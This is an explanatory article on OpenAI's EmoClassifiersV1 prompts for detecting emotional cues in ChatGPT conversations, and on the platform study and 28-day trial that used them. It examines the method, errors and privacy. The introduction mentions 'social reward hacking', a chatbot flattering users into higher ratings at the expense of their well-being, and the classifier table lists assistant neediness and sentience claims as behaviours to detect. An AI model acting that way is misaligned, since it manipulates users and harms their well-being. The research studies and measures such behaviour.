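# EmoClassifiersV1: automated detection of emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

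## How EmoClassifiersV1 labels a conversation

EmoClassifiersV1 is a set of 25 written prompts that a large language model uses to label chatbot conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user confiding a problem or a chatbot calling the user "honey". OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, built the set and released it in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompts and applies them in two studies, an analysis of conversations on the ChatGPT platform and a 28-day randomized trial.

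ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, but it converses fluently and in the first person, and some people come to treat it as company. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint post with the MIT Media Lab, presents the research as a way to learn how such use affects people's social and emotional lives. A chatbot that responds well to feelings can give real support, but it can also learn to exploit them, for instance by flattering users into higher ratings at the expense of their longer-term well-being. Phang and colleagues call this "social reward hacking". To study either possibility, OpenAI first had to find the emotional conversations among a very large number of ordinary ones, and it wanted to do so without having people read the conversations.

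OpenAI's researchers built the classifiers and ran the platform analysis. The MIT Media Lab's researchers advised on the accompanying survey questions, and the two groups designed, ran and analysed the trial together. OpenAI therefore built the tool used to study its own product, which is one reason it matters that outsiders can inspect it. The code and prompts are in a public repository, OpenAI's *emoclassifiers* (2025), under a permissive open-source licence. A companion repository, MIT Media Lab's *chatbot-psychosocial-study* (2025), contains the definitions of the Media Lab's SocialClassifiers, which extend OpenAI's set to label helpful and socially improper behaviour in a chatbot's replies. It refers users to a sample script in OpenAI's repository for running them.

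### Cues, use and the model as classifier

An affective cue is a sign in a particular exchange that emotion is shaping it, from the user's side or the chatbot's. Affective use, a broader concept, means using a chatbot for emotional reasons, such as seeking support or managing mood, and not only for information or tasks. Cues appear in the text, but affective use depends on the person's motives, so one can occur without the other. Someone who warmly thanks the chatbot for fixing a spreadsheet leaves a cue despite having come for practical help, while someone who asks trivia questions all evening because the house is empty may leave none. The classifiers detect cues, and any statement about affective use is an inference from them.

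For EmoClassifiersV1, the researchers write a question in plain English, attach a piece of conversation, and instruct a general-purpose language model to reply with one of a few permitted words. A program records the reply as the label. A conventional text classifier learns its categories from many labelled examples, whereas this one can be changed by editing the question. OpenAI drew its questions from the research literature and from data it already had, including data from the red-teaming of its GPT-4o model, in which testers deliberately probe a system for bad behaviour.

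A conversation's labels depend on how the model running the prompts interprets each question. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that performance varies with the model, but they do not name the one they used. (They do name GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for a separate task, sorting the trial's conversations by topic.) The same prompts may therefore produce somewhat different labels on another model.

### From a conversation to a rate

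A language classifier runs first and removes every conversation that is not in English. Five top-level classifiers then look at each remaining conversation as a whole:

- Loneliness: language that suggests isolation or emotional loneliness.
- Vulnerability: openness about struggles or sensitive emotions.
- Problematic Use: signs of compulsive or unhealthy interaction. (A questionnaire score in the trial has the same name. The classifier judges the text of a conversation, while the score comes from participants' own answers.)
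- Self-Esteem: self-doubt or expressions of worth.
- Potentially Dependent: hints that the user depends on the model for emotional validation or support.

The five top-level classifiers also act as a filter. OpenAI linked each of the twenty narrower sub-classifiers to one or more of them, and a sub-classifier runs only if at least one of its linked top-level classifiers is positive. Otherwise the program skips it and records a negative. The filter is there to save queries, since most conversations on the platform have little emotional content. For a conversation with 15 user messages and 15 replies, the top-level stage takes five queries, while running every sub-classifier would take another 300. The twelve sub-classifiers for user messages would need 180 of these, the six for assistant messages 90, and the two for exchanges (a user message plus the reply to it) 30.

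When the filter allows a sub-classifier to run, the model judges each relevant message or exchange in turn and answers yes, no or unsure. The next step needs a true or false value, and Phang and colleagues do not state which one "unsure" becomes. The choice could matter a good deal. If the model is unsure about 2% of messages, independently of one another, and "unsure" counts as true, a conversation with 20 relevant messages has a 33% chance of at least one positive from unsure answers alone. If "unsure" counts as false, those answers add no positives.

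If a sub-classifier flags even one message, the whole conversation counts as an activation for that sub-classifier. For the platform study, OpenAI used a variant in which the model judges the whole conversation in one query. Either way, a user's activation rate is the share of their conversations with an activation, so a user with activations in five of fifty conversations has a rate of 10%. The rate doesn't measure how much emotion a conversation contains, so a user with one long, anguished conversation and nine requests for recipes also has a rate of 10%.

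The table gives the twenty sub-classifiers by target, with the prompts in paraphrase.

| Target | Sub-classifier | What should activate it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Affectionate Language | Affectionate or appreciative words to the chatbot |
| | Alleviating Loneliness | Using the chatbot for company |
| | Attributing Human Qualities | Treating the chatbot as human-like |
| | Desire for Feelings | A wish that the assistant had feelings |
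| | Distress from Unavailability | Distress when the chatbot is down, slow or unhelpful |
| | Eagerness for Future Interactions | Looking forward to the next conversation |
| | Fear of Addiction | A stated fear of addiction |
| | Non-Normative Language | Excessive swearing or demeaning language |
| | Prefer Chatbot | Preferring the chatbot to people for emotional talk |
| | Seeking Support | Seeking emotional support or comfort |
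| | Sharing Problems | Disclosing personal problems or experiences |
| | Trust in Support | Confidence in the chatbot's support |
| Assistant message | Demands | Neediness or clinginess towards the user |
| | Expression of Affection | (The paper prints no prompt) |
| | Expression of Desire | The assistant's own wish for some outcome |
| | Personal Questions | A personal question, or marked interest in the user |
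| | Pet Name | A name such as "sweetie" |
| | Sentience | A claim to be sentient |
| Exchange | Inquiry into Personal Information | Deeply personal or sensitive questions from the assistant |
| | Relationship Title | Asking for or accepting a title such as "girlfriend" |

The paper's appendix contains 19 of the 25 classifier prompts. The text and the charts by Phang and colleagues include six classifiers for assistant messages, but the appendix has prompts for only five, because Expression of Affection is missing. The appendix also omits the five top-level prompts, which make up the filter that every other label depends on. The paper gives only one-line descriptions of these five.

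Some classifiers are broader than their names suggest, so a chart of activation rates is much easier to interpret alongside the prompts. The indicators for Distress from Unavailability include frustration when the chatbot is "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose", so a user who snaps at a wrong answer could activate it without being attached to the chatbot. One of the positive examples in the prompt for Expression of Desire is an assistant that wants to help the user with a problem, which is close to routine politeness. Affectionate Language covers appreciation as well as affection.

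### One prompt, worked through

All the sub-classifiers share a template, which the paper illustrates with the Pet Name question. The template begins by giving the model the role of an analyst of the emotional content of chatbot conversations. It then gives the task's title and the question, which here is whether the assistant's message involves a pet name, such as "honey", "sweetie" or "baby". Some general rules follow, and then the conversation. In the sample, the user greets ChatGPT and the assistant offers to help. The user then calls the assistant a best friend and asks whether it knew that, and the assistant replies "Neat!" Asterisks around the speaker's tag mark this last message as the one to judge, and the earlier ones serve only as context. The template ends by repeating the question (only its first line, if the prompt is long) and asking for yes, no or unsure.

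The right answer here is no. "Neat!" contains no pet name, and the user's declaration, however warm, is not the message in question.

If the marked message is the user's declaration instead, the sub-classifier for Affectionate Language should return yes, since its prompt lists "You're a great friend" as an indicator. Alleviating Loneliness would probably activate too, even if the user isn't lonely, because its indicators include referring to the chatbot as a friend. One remark can therefore activate two sub-classifiers, so high scores on several of them don't necessarily reflect different behaviors. Relationship Title is harder to judge. "Best friend" is arguably a title and "Neat!" arguably accepts it, but the prompt's examples are boyfriend, girlfriend, husband and wife, so a careful human might well answer "unsure".

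In the full procedure, these questions would apply only if a top-level classifier had first come out positive. It is not obvious that one would for a cheerful conversation of four short messages.

The template's general rules cover text that is emotional but not about the user and the chatbot. When a user asks for help with a fictional story or requests an image, the model should ignore the story or the image description in its judgement. Without these rules, a novelist drafting a break-up scene would appear heartbroken, and a user requesting a picture of a weeping child would appear distressed. The model should also answer no for a message with no emotional content, and may answer no for an extremely short message that contains too little to judge.

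These rules don't settle how to label role-play. A user who has the chatbot play a devoted girlfriend is in a sense making up a story, but is also receiving affection from a chatbot, which the sub-classifiers are meant to detect. The template has no instruction for this case, so the label depends on the model that runs the prompt.

### Errors that come with the design

The filter can miss cues, and the sub-classifiers can miss some of what it lets through. If the top-level stage catches 80% of the conversations that contain some cue, and the sub-classifier catches 90% of those, together they find 72%. These figures are only illustrative, as Phang and colleagues publish no such rates. The filter probably misses some kinds of cue more often than others, because all five top-level themes concern the user's state of mind, while six of the sub-classifiers concern the assistant's behaviour. For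 example, an assistant calling the user "sweetie" in a conversation about roasting a chicken is a cue, but nothing in that conversation suggests loneliness or dependence, so the Pet Name sub-classifier may never run. On the other hand, the filter reduces false alarms by keeping thousands of unemotional conversations from going through the twenty sub-classifiers.

Longer conversations are more likely to be labeled wrongly, because one positive message marks the whole conversation. If a sub-classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false activation in a conversation of n messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 10 messages and 63% for 100. This would bias a study of heavy use, since people who have long conversations with ChatGPT would look more emotional than people who have short ones, even if neither group ever expressed a feeling.

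Phang and colleagues recognise the problem and offer a correction. Let N be the number of messages that the sub-classifier judged in a conversation, m the number of positives among them, and K the length of a standard conversation. If N is smaller than K, the score stays as it was: 1 if there is any positive, 0 if there is none. If N is at least K, the score becomes

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that K messages drawn at random from the conversation include no positive, so the score is the probability that they include at least one. In effect, the correction cuts every long conversation down to standard length before applying the old rule.

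If a conversation has N = 40 messages, of which m = 1 is positive, and K = 10 are sampled, the probability that the sample misses the positive message is C(39, 10)/C(40, 10) = 30/40. The conversation therefore scores 0.25 instead of 1. With four positives among the 40 messages, the score rises to about 0.70.

If errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate, the correction stops the average false score from growing with conversation length. A random sample of 10 messages has a 9.6% chance of containing a false positive whether the conversation has 10 messages or 100. But the correction applies equally to true positives, so a conversation in which the user admits once in 40 messages to having nobody else to talk to also scores 0.25. Whether that score is reasonable depends on whether one wants to know how dense the cues are or whether any occurred at all.

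Phang and colleagues tried the adjusted score on the trial data, with participants in ten groups by total time spent with the chatbot. The pattern across the groups stayed much the same, which is some evidence that conversation length alone did not create it. The heaviest users scored relatively lower than before, as one would expect if they also have longer conversations. The paper does not give the value of K used in the comparison. Its main results use the unadjusted score, which the researchers kept because it is simpler to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the separate report on the trial, counts activations by message instead.

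### What OpenAI checked, and the second version

OpenAI validated each classifier against "a small set of internal conversation examples". The paper does not give the size of these sets, and it does not report precision (the share of activations that are correct) or recall (the share of real cues that the classifier finds). The other evidence is indirect, a correlation between activations and what users said about ChatGPT in a survey.

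The missing precision figures matter most for rare labels. If a sub-classifier finds every real cue but also activates wrongly on 1% of the conversations without one, about 96% of its activations are correct when the cue occurs in 20% of conversations, but only about a third are correct when it occurs in 0.5%. Assistants' claims of sentience seem to be about that rare, since the chart for this label from a preliminary run on 398,707 conversations has a scale that reaches only about half a percent. The classifiers could therefore be quite dependable for Personal Questions and close to useless for Sentience, and the published validation would not reveal the difference.

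Phang and colleagues claim little for individual labels. They present the output as descriptive statistics about patterns of conversation, and OpenAI warns that the classifiers may miss important nuances. This defence is partly fair, because a comparison between two groups can still be valid with many wrong labels if the errors affect both groups equally. However, conversation length is one known cause of unequal errors.

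After the early results from the first set, OpenAI built a larger one, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers. Each has a prompt and a list of clarifying criteria, both with optional alternative wordings. A researcher can use these to ask the same question in several ways and, for example, accept an activation only where the answers agree. In the first set, each label depends on a single wording, so any quirk in that wording directly affects the results. OpenAI also gave each new classifier its own internal validation set, though the paper reports no accuracy figures from these either.

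The second set has no top-level filter, so all 53 classifiers run on every conversation. This takes much more computation per conversation, and OpenAI ran the set only on the trial's 31,857 conversations. Unfiltered results could also be used to estimate how many cues the first version's filter missed, at least where the two sets overlap, but the paper does not make that comparison.

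## What the classifiers found among heavy ChatGPT voice users

OpenAI first tried the classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, after removing personally identifying information. Some were typed, and the rest used one of two voice modes. Standard Voice Mode transcribes the user's speech, passes the text to a language model and reads the answer aloud. In Advanced Voice Mode, which was new at the time, a single model takes in and produces audio. Phang and colleagues report that most classifiers activated 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

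People choose when to talk and when to type, and someone who wants company is probably more likely to talk than someone with code to debug. The higher rates of emotional cues among voice users therefore don't show that talking to a machine makes people emotional. Standard Voice Mode, the less lifelike of the two, had slightly higher rates than Advanced Voice Mode, which doesn't fit well with the idea that lifelike speech is responsible. Phang and colleagues suggest that users had not yet got used to the newer mode. They also found no clear excess of cues among voice users in the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, and they take this as a sign that people looking for emotional engagement choose voice.

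The raw difference also appears in data that OpenAI did not collect. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed chat histories that 300 users had donated for research. Users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of audio turns (a turn is one user message and its reply) and 13.7% of other turns. Karnam and colleagues think speech makes it easier to treat the system as a social partner. Self-selection could explain the difference equally well, because these participants also chose how to communicate.

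### Power users and control users

For the main study, OpenAI compared two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. Once a user ranked among the day's top 1,000 senders of Advanced Voice Mode messages, OpenAI classed them as a power user and followed their conversations for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of the mode's users.

The study began in the last quarter of 2024, and OpenAI followed the power users over three months. It made roughly 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. That is about 12 per conversation instead of the full 25, because the filter skips many sub-classifiers. (The "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" in OpenAI's joint post with the Media Lab seems to be a count of classifications, so the number of conversations was far smaller.)

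The classifiers worked from text transcripts, so they could not detect emotion in a user's voice, such as shaking, unless the words also conveyed it. Because the model judged each whole conversation in one query, OpenAI could not apply the length correction, which relies on a count of positive messages. Length could still distort the results, although the direction is less obvious than before, because a longer transcript may contain more cues for the model to find but also makes them easier to miss.

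Power users had higher activation rates than control users on every classifier. The rate was more than double for some classifiers, including Pet Name, Expression of Desire and Demands, which all judge the assistant's messages. Since both groups used the same product, power users may have elicited different behaviour from it, perhaps by asking for it. Custom Instructions, a setting in which users describe how ChatGPT should respond, do not seem to explain the difference, because power users with and without them had similar distributions of rates. False alarms may also explain part of the gap for Pet Name, since pet names are rare.

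OpenAI also surveyed both groups in mid-November 2024, using a pop-up with eleven multiple-choice questions. It received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. For ten of the questions, users rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. The last question asked whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people.

The groups looked much more alike here. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of either group did. They were also slightly more likely to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Oddly, control users reported enjoying casual conversation with it slightly more than power users did.

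Averaging may explain part of the contrast between the survey and the labels. If only a few power users are deeply attached, the group's mean answer will barely move. It also matters who answered, because the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the web interface, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. The answers therefore come from voice users who also used the website and chose to respond, and there is no good way to tell how the others would have answered.

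### The top tenth

OpenAI then looked only at the power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English, about 6,000 people. For each classifier, it calculated every user's activation rate and ranked the users from lowest to highest. On most classifiers, most users had a rate at or near zero, often below 1%. Rates rose in the top tenth of users and exceeded 50% for a small number of them.

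Suppose that nine in ten users have an activation rate of 1%, the tenth has a rate of 30%, and all have equally many conversations. The top tenth then produces 77% of the activations, and the average rate is 3.9%, which describes neither group. Phang and colleagues urge researchers to study the heaviest users separately, mainly because a platform-wide average could hide a severe effect on a few people.

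Random error cannot account for rates that high. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of conversations at random, about one in thirteen users with 20 conversations would have three or more flagged, a rate of at least 15%, but practically nobody would reach 50%. Repeated errors on the same user are a more serious possibility. Someone who practises English every evening by acting out dialogues with ChatGPT might trigger the same classifier each time without being attached to the chatbot. OpenAI also ranked users separately for each classifier, so there is a small group of top users for each one, and the groups for Pet Name and Seeking Support, for example, may or may not overlap heavily.

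The joint post's broader conclusion is that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The evidence supports this well for the share of conversations with detectable cues, but less well for the number of people involved. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would be more than 400,000 people. The true figure can't be estimated from this study because OpenAI selected its power users for their extreme use.

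About 400 power users answered the survey and met the language requirement, so OpenAI could compare their answers with the classifiers' labels for their conversations. Users who agreed or strongly agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" tended to have higher rates on the top-level classifiers. They also had higher rates on Seeking Support, Attributing Human Qualities, and Expression of Affection, the last of which concerns the assistant's side of the conversation.

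This comparison is the best published evidence that the platform labels track something real, since the survey answers came from users and not from a model. But it is weaker than it looks, because some prompts list calling the chatbot a friend as an indicator, so part of the match is people using the same word in a survey and in a chat. The people who agreed were also a minority of a small group, and a correlation across users cannot replace the missing precision and recall figures.

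### Trends over three months

To test whether people became more emotional with ChatGPT as they kept using it, OpenAI calculated the fraction of each power user's daily conversations that activated each classifier. It then fitted a straight line to those fractions for each user and classifier. A slope of 0.002 per day, for example, means that the activation rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, or 18 points over 90 days. The analysis covered only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the group.

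Most users' slopes were flat or falling, while a small group had rising ones. Phang and colleagues conclude that most users changed little over the period, but a small subset changed noticeably in one direction or the other.

The falling slopes are hard to interpret because power users entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and such days tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. For example, someone who normally sends 40 voice messages a day might send 600 on the day after a break-up. That person would enter the group at an emotional peak, and their activation rate would then fall as life returned to normal, whatever ChatGPT's longer-term influence. If an attachment had been growing for weeks before the peak, the study would have recorded only the decline. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the entry rule may bias the behaviour they observed.

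The rising group is uncertain for a different reason. On a day with a single conversation, the daily fraction can only be 0 or 1, so chance can strongly affect the fitted line. If a user has one conversation a day for 14 consecutive days, each with the same 20% chance of an activation, the true trend is zero, but the fitted slope has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points a day. Among thousands of users, some will appear to be rising steeply, and about as many to be falling steeply, even if nobody has changed. Phang and colleagues do not report how many users would appear to be rising by chance.

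OpenAI found mostly stability, but Karnam and colleagues found growth. In their donated histories, the average share of a participant's turns that treated ChatGPT as a companion rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. The two findings can be reconciled, because a rise of 3.4 points in about thirteen months is less than one point in three months, which would be hard to detect in OpenAI's noisy slopes. Karnam and colleagues also had people's earlier conversations, and did not start following them at a peak. But they had only 300 participants, all with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and given up.

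Even a reliable upward slope would not show what caused it. A user might confide more because the chatbot is warm and attentive, because a parent has died, or because they were lonely to begin with and have slowly come to trust it. Phang and colleagues say they lack the information about users to separate the effects of the model's behaviour from those of events in people's lives.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside evidence that a user's own state matters. It linked the histories of 766 consenting users to a questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the previous two weeks. Among people at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms, a model labelled 2.2% of conversations as involving loneliness or isolation, against 0.8% for the others. So the users with the highest rates in OpenAI's study may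 well include many who were already struggling. But participants filled in the questionnaire after most of these conversations, and Sehgal and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether using ChatGPT affected the symptoms. OpenAI's data also leave the direction of influence open.

### How OpenAI handled the conversations

The paper's privacy appendix, together with its account of the methods, describes a procedure with four main steps.

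1. OpenAI counted each Advanced Voice Mode user's daily messages and chose the power users from these counts alone.
2. It offered the survey and linked each response to the user's internal identifier.
3. An automated process ran the classifiers on the power users' conversations and on a random sample of the control users' conversations. It returned only category labels, and the study stored no conversation text.
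4. For power users, OpenAI joined the labels to the survey answers through the identifier. It analysed the control users' answers only in aggregate.

This procedure protects users' privacy by keeping OpenAI's researchers from reading what they said. An analyst could learn that a conversation had activated the Sharing Problems classifier without learning what the problem was. This protection is substantial because the conversations of most interest to the study are also the ones people would least want a stranger to read.

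Automated classification does not make the users anonymous. OpenAI describes removing identifying information for the preliminary run, but the main study needed identifiers to follow people over time and match their survey answers. The resulting records are sensitive even without any text. A record might show that the Loneliness classifier activated in 40% of an account's conversations, and that the account's owner finds ChatGPT more comfortable than people. Phang and colleagues state that OpenAI did not use the identifier to connect these records with other metadata. This is a rule about how staff used the data, so users have to trust that staff followed it.

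Nor does the appendix contain a mathematical guarantee. The usual standard for one is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what an organisation publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google system for summarising chatbot use, define it as follows. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, M a randomised procedure that produces the published output, and E any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

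Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so an observer can learn very little from the output about whether that record was included. Organisations usually achieve this by adding random noise to their statistics. How well this protects a person depends on what counts as a record. In Urania, a record is one conversation, so a person with hundreds of conversations gets a weaker guarantee for the whole collection than for any one of them.

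Phang and colleagues do not describe adding noise to their published charts or setting a minimum group size. The practical privacy risk is probably small, since averages over thousands of people reveal little about any one of them. However, the ranked curves plot individual users' rates, including the most extreme ones, and nobody has calculated a limit on what such charts could disclose. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for other statistics. Its Signals programme, introduced to publish regular figures on ChatGPT use (OpenAI, 2026), applies differential privacy and minimum group sizes, and excludes users who have opted out of having their data used for training. The 2025 study excluded people who reported being under 18, but Phang and colleagues do not mention excluding users who had opted out.

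Users could decline the survey, but Phang and colleagues don't describe asking users for permission to classify their conversations for this study. They say the work followed OpenAI's user data policy. They also argue that platform users should be informed of, and opt in to, any experiment on emotional well-being, and they obtained explicit consent from the trial's participants. They treat the platform study differently because it only observed users and didn't change their experience. Some users would accept that distinction, but others might object to a company labelling them as lonely or dependent without asking, even if nobody reads their conversations.

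The privacy method also means that nobody can check a surprising label against the conversation that produced it. Karnam and colleagues could read the donated chat histories they studied, so they labelled 50 conversations by hand and found the model's labels were right 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. OpenAI has published no comparable accuracy check for its platform data. Outsiders can run the public prompts on their own conversations, but they cannot repeat the study on OpenAI's data.

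Fixed questions also limit what a study can discover. EmoClassifiersV1 can detect a cue even if it occurs in only one conversation, but it will miss any kind of attachment that nobody wrote a prompt for. Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude chatbot, instead groups similar conversations into clusters and describes each cluster. This can uncover uses that nobody anticipated, but it misses rare ones because Clio discards clusters with too few accounts.

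Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research groups design their own studies with it. The groups received only aggregated results, never the conversations. The pilot partly addresses the problem of outside replication. Anthropic (2026) reports that results depended on how researchers worded their questions, and that errors were hard to catch when nobody could read the underlying chats. The groups therefore tested their questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check the answers, but some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. OpenAI's small internal validation sets carry the same risk, since a prompt that passes on chosen examples may do worse on transcripts from several thousand voice users.

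## What the 28-day trial found

In the platform study, people chose whether to talk or type, so OpenAI could not tell how much the mode had shaped the conversation. In the trial, the researchers gave each participant a new ChatGPT account set to a randomly chosen mode. OpenAI said it wanted to learn how features such as the model's personality and the use of speech affect people's loneliness, social lives and attachment to the chatbot.

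### Nine conditions and four questionnaires

The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service. Participants had to use the account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. The 981 who finished each received $100.

The trial had three modes. Text participants had Advanced Voice Mode switched off. The other two groups had it switched on, with hidden instructions that changed the model's usual personality, making it more professional and emotionally distant in the "neutral voice" group and more engaging in the "engaging voice" group. The researchers combined each mode with each of three tasks. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest received no topic. Each of the nine resulting conditions had at least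 99 finishers, and the average was 109.

The two voices can be compared directly because only their instructions differ. Comparing text with voice is harder. Neither voice used ChatGPT's ordinary personality, and Phang and colleagues describe no such change for text, so a difference between text and neutral voice could come from the speech or from the neutral voice's aloofness. Participants in the voice groups could also type, because the platform had no way to stop them.

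Four questionnaires supplied the outcomes. Each score is the average of a participant's answers.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | A higher score means | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | Feeling lonelier | Day one |
| Socialization | LSNS-6, from the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | More contact with family and friends | Day one |
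| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, from the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | More distress at separation and more felt need | End of week one |
| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | More preoccupation and loss of control | End of week one |

The trial therefore measures changes in emotional dependence and problematic use over only the last three weeks. If someone became attached to the chatbot in the first few days, their starting score already includes that attachment, so it doesn't count as a change.

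The researchers registered their main questions before the trial began, which kept them from choosing questions to suit the results. They asked whether the engaging voice would lead to different outcomes from the other two modes, and whether personal tasks would lead to different outcomes from the other two tasks.

### No clear effect of the mode or the task

The published findings have changed. In March 2025, Phang and colleagues reported that among people with equal usage time, both voice groups ended up with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than the text group. The advantage shrank with longer use, and people who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. Personal tasks were associated with more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and problematic use.

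*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the trial report, found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. This result should replace the earlier one, so the trial is not evidence that talking to ChatGPT is better for people than typing.

The March comparison held usage time constant, which is a weakness because the mode can change usage time. Suppose the engaging voice makes everyone use ChatGPT for five minutes a day longer than they would with text, so that a person who would have typed for ten minutes talks for fifteen. The analysis compares this person with someone who types for fifteen minutes, and who may well have been lonelier to begin with. The voice then appears to reduce loneliness even if it didn't. Something like this may have happened, since the engaging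 voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. It is unclear whether this explains the change between versions.

The trial may also have been too small to detect some real effects. With about 327 finishers per mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. If the engaging voice raised dependence by a full standard deviation in one person in twenty and had no effect on the rest, the group average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial would probably miss it. Phang and colleagues add that 28 days may be too short, and that people assigned a topic and a voice probably get less attached than people who use ChatGPT by choice.

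Another concern is that 61% of the recruits did not finish. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different if different kinds of people drop out of each one. For example, lonely participants might have been more likely to quit if they were assigned the aloof voice than the friendly one. Similar numbers of people finished in each condition, which is mildly reassuring, but the kinds of people who left could still have differed.

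### The missing group

Averaged over all nine conditions, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, and they also socialized less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT eased their loneliness or took the place of their friends, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. The season could have changed their scores, or filling in questionnaires about their feelings every day. Phang and colleagues list a group without a chatbot among the things they would add if they ran the trial again.

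A later experiment included comparison groups that didn't use a chatbot. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person reported lower loneliness. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The experiment studied new students and a different chatbot, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it weakens the case that ChatGPT caused the fall in loneliness in the longer trial.

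### People who used it more

Most participants used the chatbot for close to 140 minutes in total, or five minutes a day for 28 days, but a few used it far more. The heaviest users ended the trial socializing less than when they began, with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. Longer use was also associated with greater loneliness. After the revision, Fang and colleagues still report consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever condition they were in.

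The correlation between total usage time and change in socialization over the month was −0.217. With 981 people, this is unlikely to be chance, but it is modest. Usage time accounts for about 4.7% of the variation in the change, so it is a poor predictor of whether any one person became more isolated.

The researchers assigned the modes and tasks, but not the extra hours participants spent with ChatGPT. If the text and voice groups had ended up differently, random assignment would have ruled out most explanations other than the mode. Heavy and light users, however, also differ in whatever led them to use ChatGPT more or less. For example, someone whose flatmate moves out in the second week may talk to ChatGPT every evening and see fewer people because of the move. Adjusting for starting scores, as the trial report does, can't remove this problem, because the flatmate left after the starting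 questionnaire. The questionnaire on problematic use also includes questions about loss of control over ChatGPT use, so some overlap with hours of use is built in.

None of this shows that heavy use is harmless. The correlation could arise whether or not long hours with a chatbot crowd out friends. Cathy Mengying Fang, the first author of the trial report, said the researchers were wary of drawing firm conclusions about how more use will affect people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. To find out, researchers would have to assign how much time people spend with the chatbot, for instance by capping some accounts at ten minutes a day and leaving others unlimited.

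On average, people assigned to the engaging voice did not have detectably worse outcomes. This is weak evidence against serious harm from longer use, since such harm should have made their outcomes worse if the voice led them to stay longer. But the voice may have added only a few minutes of use a day, and it may have had some benefit that offset the harm.

The socialization scores also contain a puzzle. People who began the trial with little social contact used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose social contact. One might therefore expect the isolated to have become more isolated. In fact they gained a little contact on average, while the most sociable participants lost some. The correlation between starting score and change was −0.069. (The paper's text attaches this figure to usage time, apparently by a slip, since the chart and the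 argument around it concern starting scores.)

Phang and colleagues point to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, which may also lie behind the power users' falling slopes. If nobody really changes, and the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between starting score and change is

−√((1 − ρ)/2)

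For a very stable questionnaire (ρ = 0.9), this comes to −0.22. Chance variation alone can therefore produce a stronger pattern than the one in the trial, so the gain among isolated participants is not evidence that ChatGPT helped them. All four outcomes had the same negative relation between starting score and change.

### What the classifiers added

OpenAI also ran EmoClassifiersV1 on all of the trial's 31,857 conversations, about 32 per participant.

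Personal tasks raised activation rates for both user and assistant messages. This is a useful check on the classifiers because the researchers knew in advance which conversations should contain more emotion, which they did not know for conversations on the platform. The check is coarse, though, since a classifier could pass it by reacting to any personal topic. The extra cues are also not evidence of affective use, because the day's instructions prompted them.

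The assistant's messages activated the classifiers more often with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, so the hidden instructions changed the model's behaviour. Judging by the labels, though, users spoke about as emotionally to one voice as to the other.

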